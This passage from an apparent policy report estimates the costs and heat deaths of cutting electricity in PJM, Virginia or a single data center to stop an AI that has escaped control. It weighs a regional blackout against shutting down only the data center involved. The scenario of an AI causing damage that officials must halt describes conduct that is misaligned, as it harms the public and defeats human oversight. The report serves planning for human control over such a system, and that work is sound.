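E = a + b × T, so T′ = (E in the blackout − a) / b.

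T′ is the outdoor temperature at which a person would normally experience the same heat as in the blackout. The existing curves then give the risk of death at T′.

In a city where nearly every home has air conditioning, *b* is small because homes stay at about 24°C whatever the weather, and dividing by it makes T′ very large. The average Phoenix resident's experienced temperature rose by 6.4°C in the simulated blackout. If *b* were 0.2, T′ would rise by 6.4 / 0.2 = 32°C.

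The results suggest that something like this happened. About nine in every 100,000 city residents die of natural causes in five ordinary days. In the simulation, 917 in every 100,000 die of heat in Phoenix, roughly a hundred times as many. Each additional degree raises the risk by about 5.5 percent on the Phoenix curve, so a hundredfold increase would require ln(100) / 0.0539, or about 85°C of additional heat. The typical figure could be lower, since a few extreme values would pull up the average. But the data behind the curve covered only outdoor temperatures between 33°C and 41°C, so the estimate goes far beyond what epidemiologists have observed.

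Stone and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for people driving somewhere cooler, evacuations, or cooling centers with mobile generators, all of which would save lives. On the other hand, their simulation sends over 800,000 people in Phoenix to emergency departments that have fewer than 3,000 beds, so many patients would not get treatment. As a rough check, they point out that 130 of about 8,200 homeless people in the Phoenix area, or 1.6 percent, died of heat in 2021, though those deaths were spread over a whole summer.

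The death toll of 13,250 is therefore best treated as a warning about desert cities rather than a forecast, though a blackout there would undoubtedly increase deaths.

### One day without power across PJM

PJM serves about 65 million people. We assume that a cut began during the October 2026 generation alert that T&D World reported, and that demand would otherwise have peaked at 111,500 MW, which is plausible for unusually warm autumn weather.

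If demand stayed at its peak for all 24 hours, the cut would leave 111,500 MW × 24 hours = 2.68 million MWh unserved. At an illustrative $10,000 per MWh, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses as a lower bound for the value of lost load, the cut would cost $26.8 billion.

A second estimate is based on the number of people affected instead of the amount of electricity lost. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in July 2026 by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for about a week to do $100 billion of damage. That is about $143 per person per day. At that rate, a one-day blackout affecting 65 million people would do about $9.3 billion of damage.

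The first figure is nearly three times the second, for several reasons:

- Demand falls at night. If it averages 85 percent of the peak, the unserved energy is 2.27 million MWh and the first figure drops to $22.7 billion.
- GovAI's rate is an average over a week, and the first day costs more than later ones. In the Chicago model, one day costs about $200 per person, while two weeks cost about $120 per person-day.
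- The price of $10,000 is too high for a region-wide blackout. Americans produce roughly $250 of goods and services per person per day, or about $16 billion across PJM, so even $22.7 billion is well above everything the region would have produced.

The next table uses sourced prices instead of the illustrative one and is based on 2.27 million MWh a day. It includes a three-day column because a one-day cut could end before many data centers' generators stopped.

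| Basis | Price | One day | Three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilean card spending, after recovery | $1,118 per MWh | $2.5 billion | $7.6 billion |
| GovAI | $143 per person-day | $9.3 billion | $28 billion |
| Chicago model | $200 per person for one day, $410 for three | $13 billion | $27 billion |
| Output method | $250 per person-day | $16 billion | $49 billion |
| Spanish employers' estimate | $7,300 per MWh | $17 billion | $50 billion |
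| Texas survey, 16-hour price | $13,581 per MWh | $31 billion | $93 billion |

The Chicago model is the best guide, because it was designed for long, widespread outages and the area it covers is part of PJM. Its estimate for one day is about $13 billion. Its estimate for three days, $27 billion, is probably too low because it assumes that people can find power nearby, but the true figure is unlikely to be far above the $49 billion the region would have produced in that time. The Texan figures are too high for either length of outage.

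All of these estimates assume that the power comes back on time and that equipment survives. Damage can raise the cost enormously. In a scenario by the insurer Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, attackers damage 50 generators and black out 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C., slightly fewer people than in GovAI's estimate. SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insurance* reports a loss of between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion for this scenario.

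At New York's rate, one day without power across PJM would cause about 600 extra deaths. The low and high ends of Anderson and Bell's estimates give a range of about 260 to 1,000. US agencies generally value a life at more than $10 million when they weigh regulations, so 600 deaths would add at least $6 billion to the cost. At Detroit's simulated rate, a blackout during a heat wave would cause about 3,000 deaths.

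A three-day blackout would cause about 1,750 deaths at New York's rate. This assumes the danger stays constant, which is doubtful. The frailest people are at greatest risk in the first hours, when their equipment fails, but hospitals run out of fuel and water later.

Gruetzemacher's rule, that a response should do no more damage than the incident, has to be adjusted for the chance that the cut fails. If officials thought a three-day cut had a one in ten chance of stopping the AI, it would meet the adjusted rule only if the AI would otherwise cause at least $270 billion in damage and 17,500 deaths, which is ten times the toll of the blackout.

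### A smaller area

Cutting power only to ComEd's territory would cost about $1.8 billion for one day and $3.7 billion for three. Applying New York's death rate to the territory's 9 million people gives about 80 deaths for one day and 240 for three. The harm is about a seventh of that from a PJM-wide cut, in line with the smaller population.

The advantage might be larger than that for a three-day cut, because outside help and places with power would be nearer. But investigators would need to know that the AI was running in northern Illinois and nowhere else in PJM.

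### Virginia's data centers and everyone else

The waste in a regional cut depends on how much of the region's load comes from data centers. If their share is *s*, then

other load lost per MW of data-center load = (1 − s) / s.

About 4,000 MW of load, most of it data centers, disconnected from the grid in Northern Virginia in July 2026. Virginia uses very roughly 16,000 MW on average. If data centers draw 4,000 MW of that, or a quarter, blacking out the state would cut off 3 MW of homes, hospitals and other businesses for every megawatt of data centers. If their share grew to a third, the ratio would be 2 to 1. Blacking out all of PJM, which has an average load of 95,000 MW, to stop the same 4,000 MW of data centers would make the ratio about 23 to 1.

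These ratios understate how much other load a regional cut would disconnect, because they count every data center as a target. If the AI were running at one 300 MW site, blacking out Virginia would cut off about 52 MW of other load for each megawatt at the site.

Cutting off that site alone would be far cheaper. At 10 kilowatts for every eight AI chips, a megawatt powers about 800 chips. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, a megawatt of them rents for $2,000 an hour, so stopping 300 MW for a day would cost about $14 million in lost rental. Blacking out Virginia's nearly 9 million people for a day would cost about $1.8 billion at the Chicago model's rate, more than 120 times as much. It would also cause around 80 deaths.

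Stopping all 4,000 MW of Virginia's data centers for a day would cost about $190 million on the same basis, still about a ninth of the cost of the statewide blackout. The actual cost could be several times the rental value, because many of these buildings run ordinary services for banks, hospitals and government offices across the country. Some of those services would switch to data centers elsewhere within minutes, but others would fail, and patients could die if hospital systems went down. A statewide blackout would put the same services at risk once the data centers' generators ran out of fuel.
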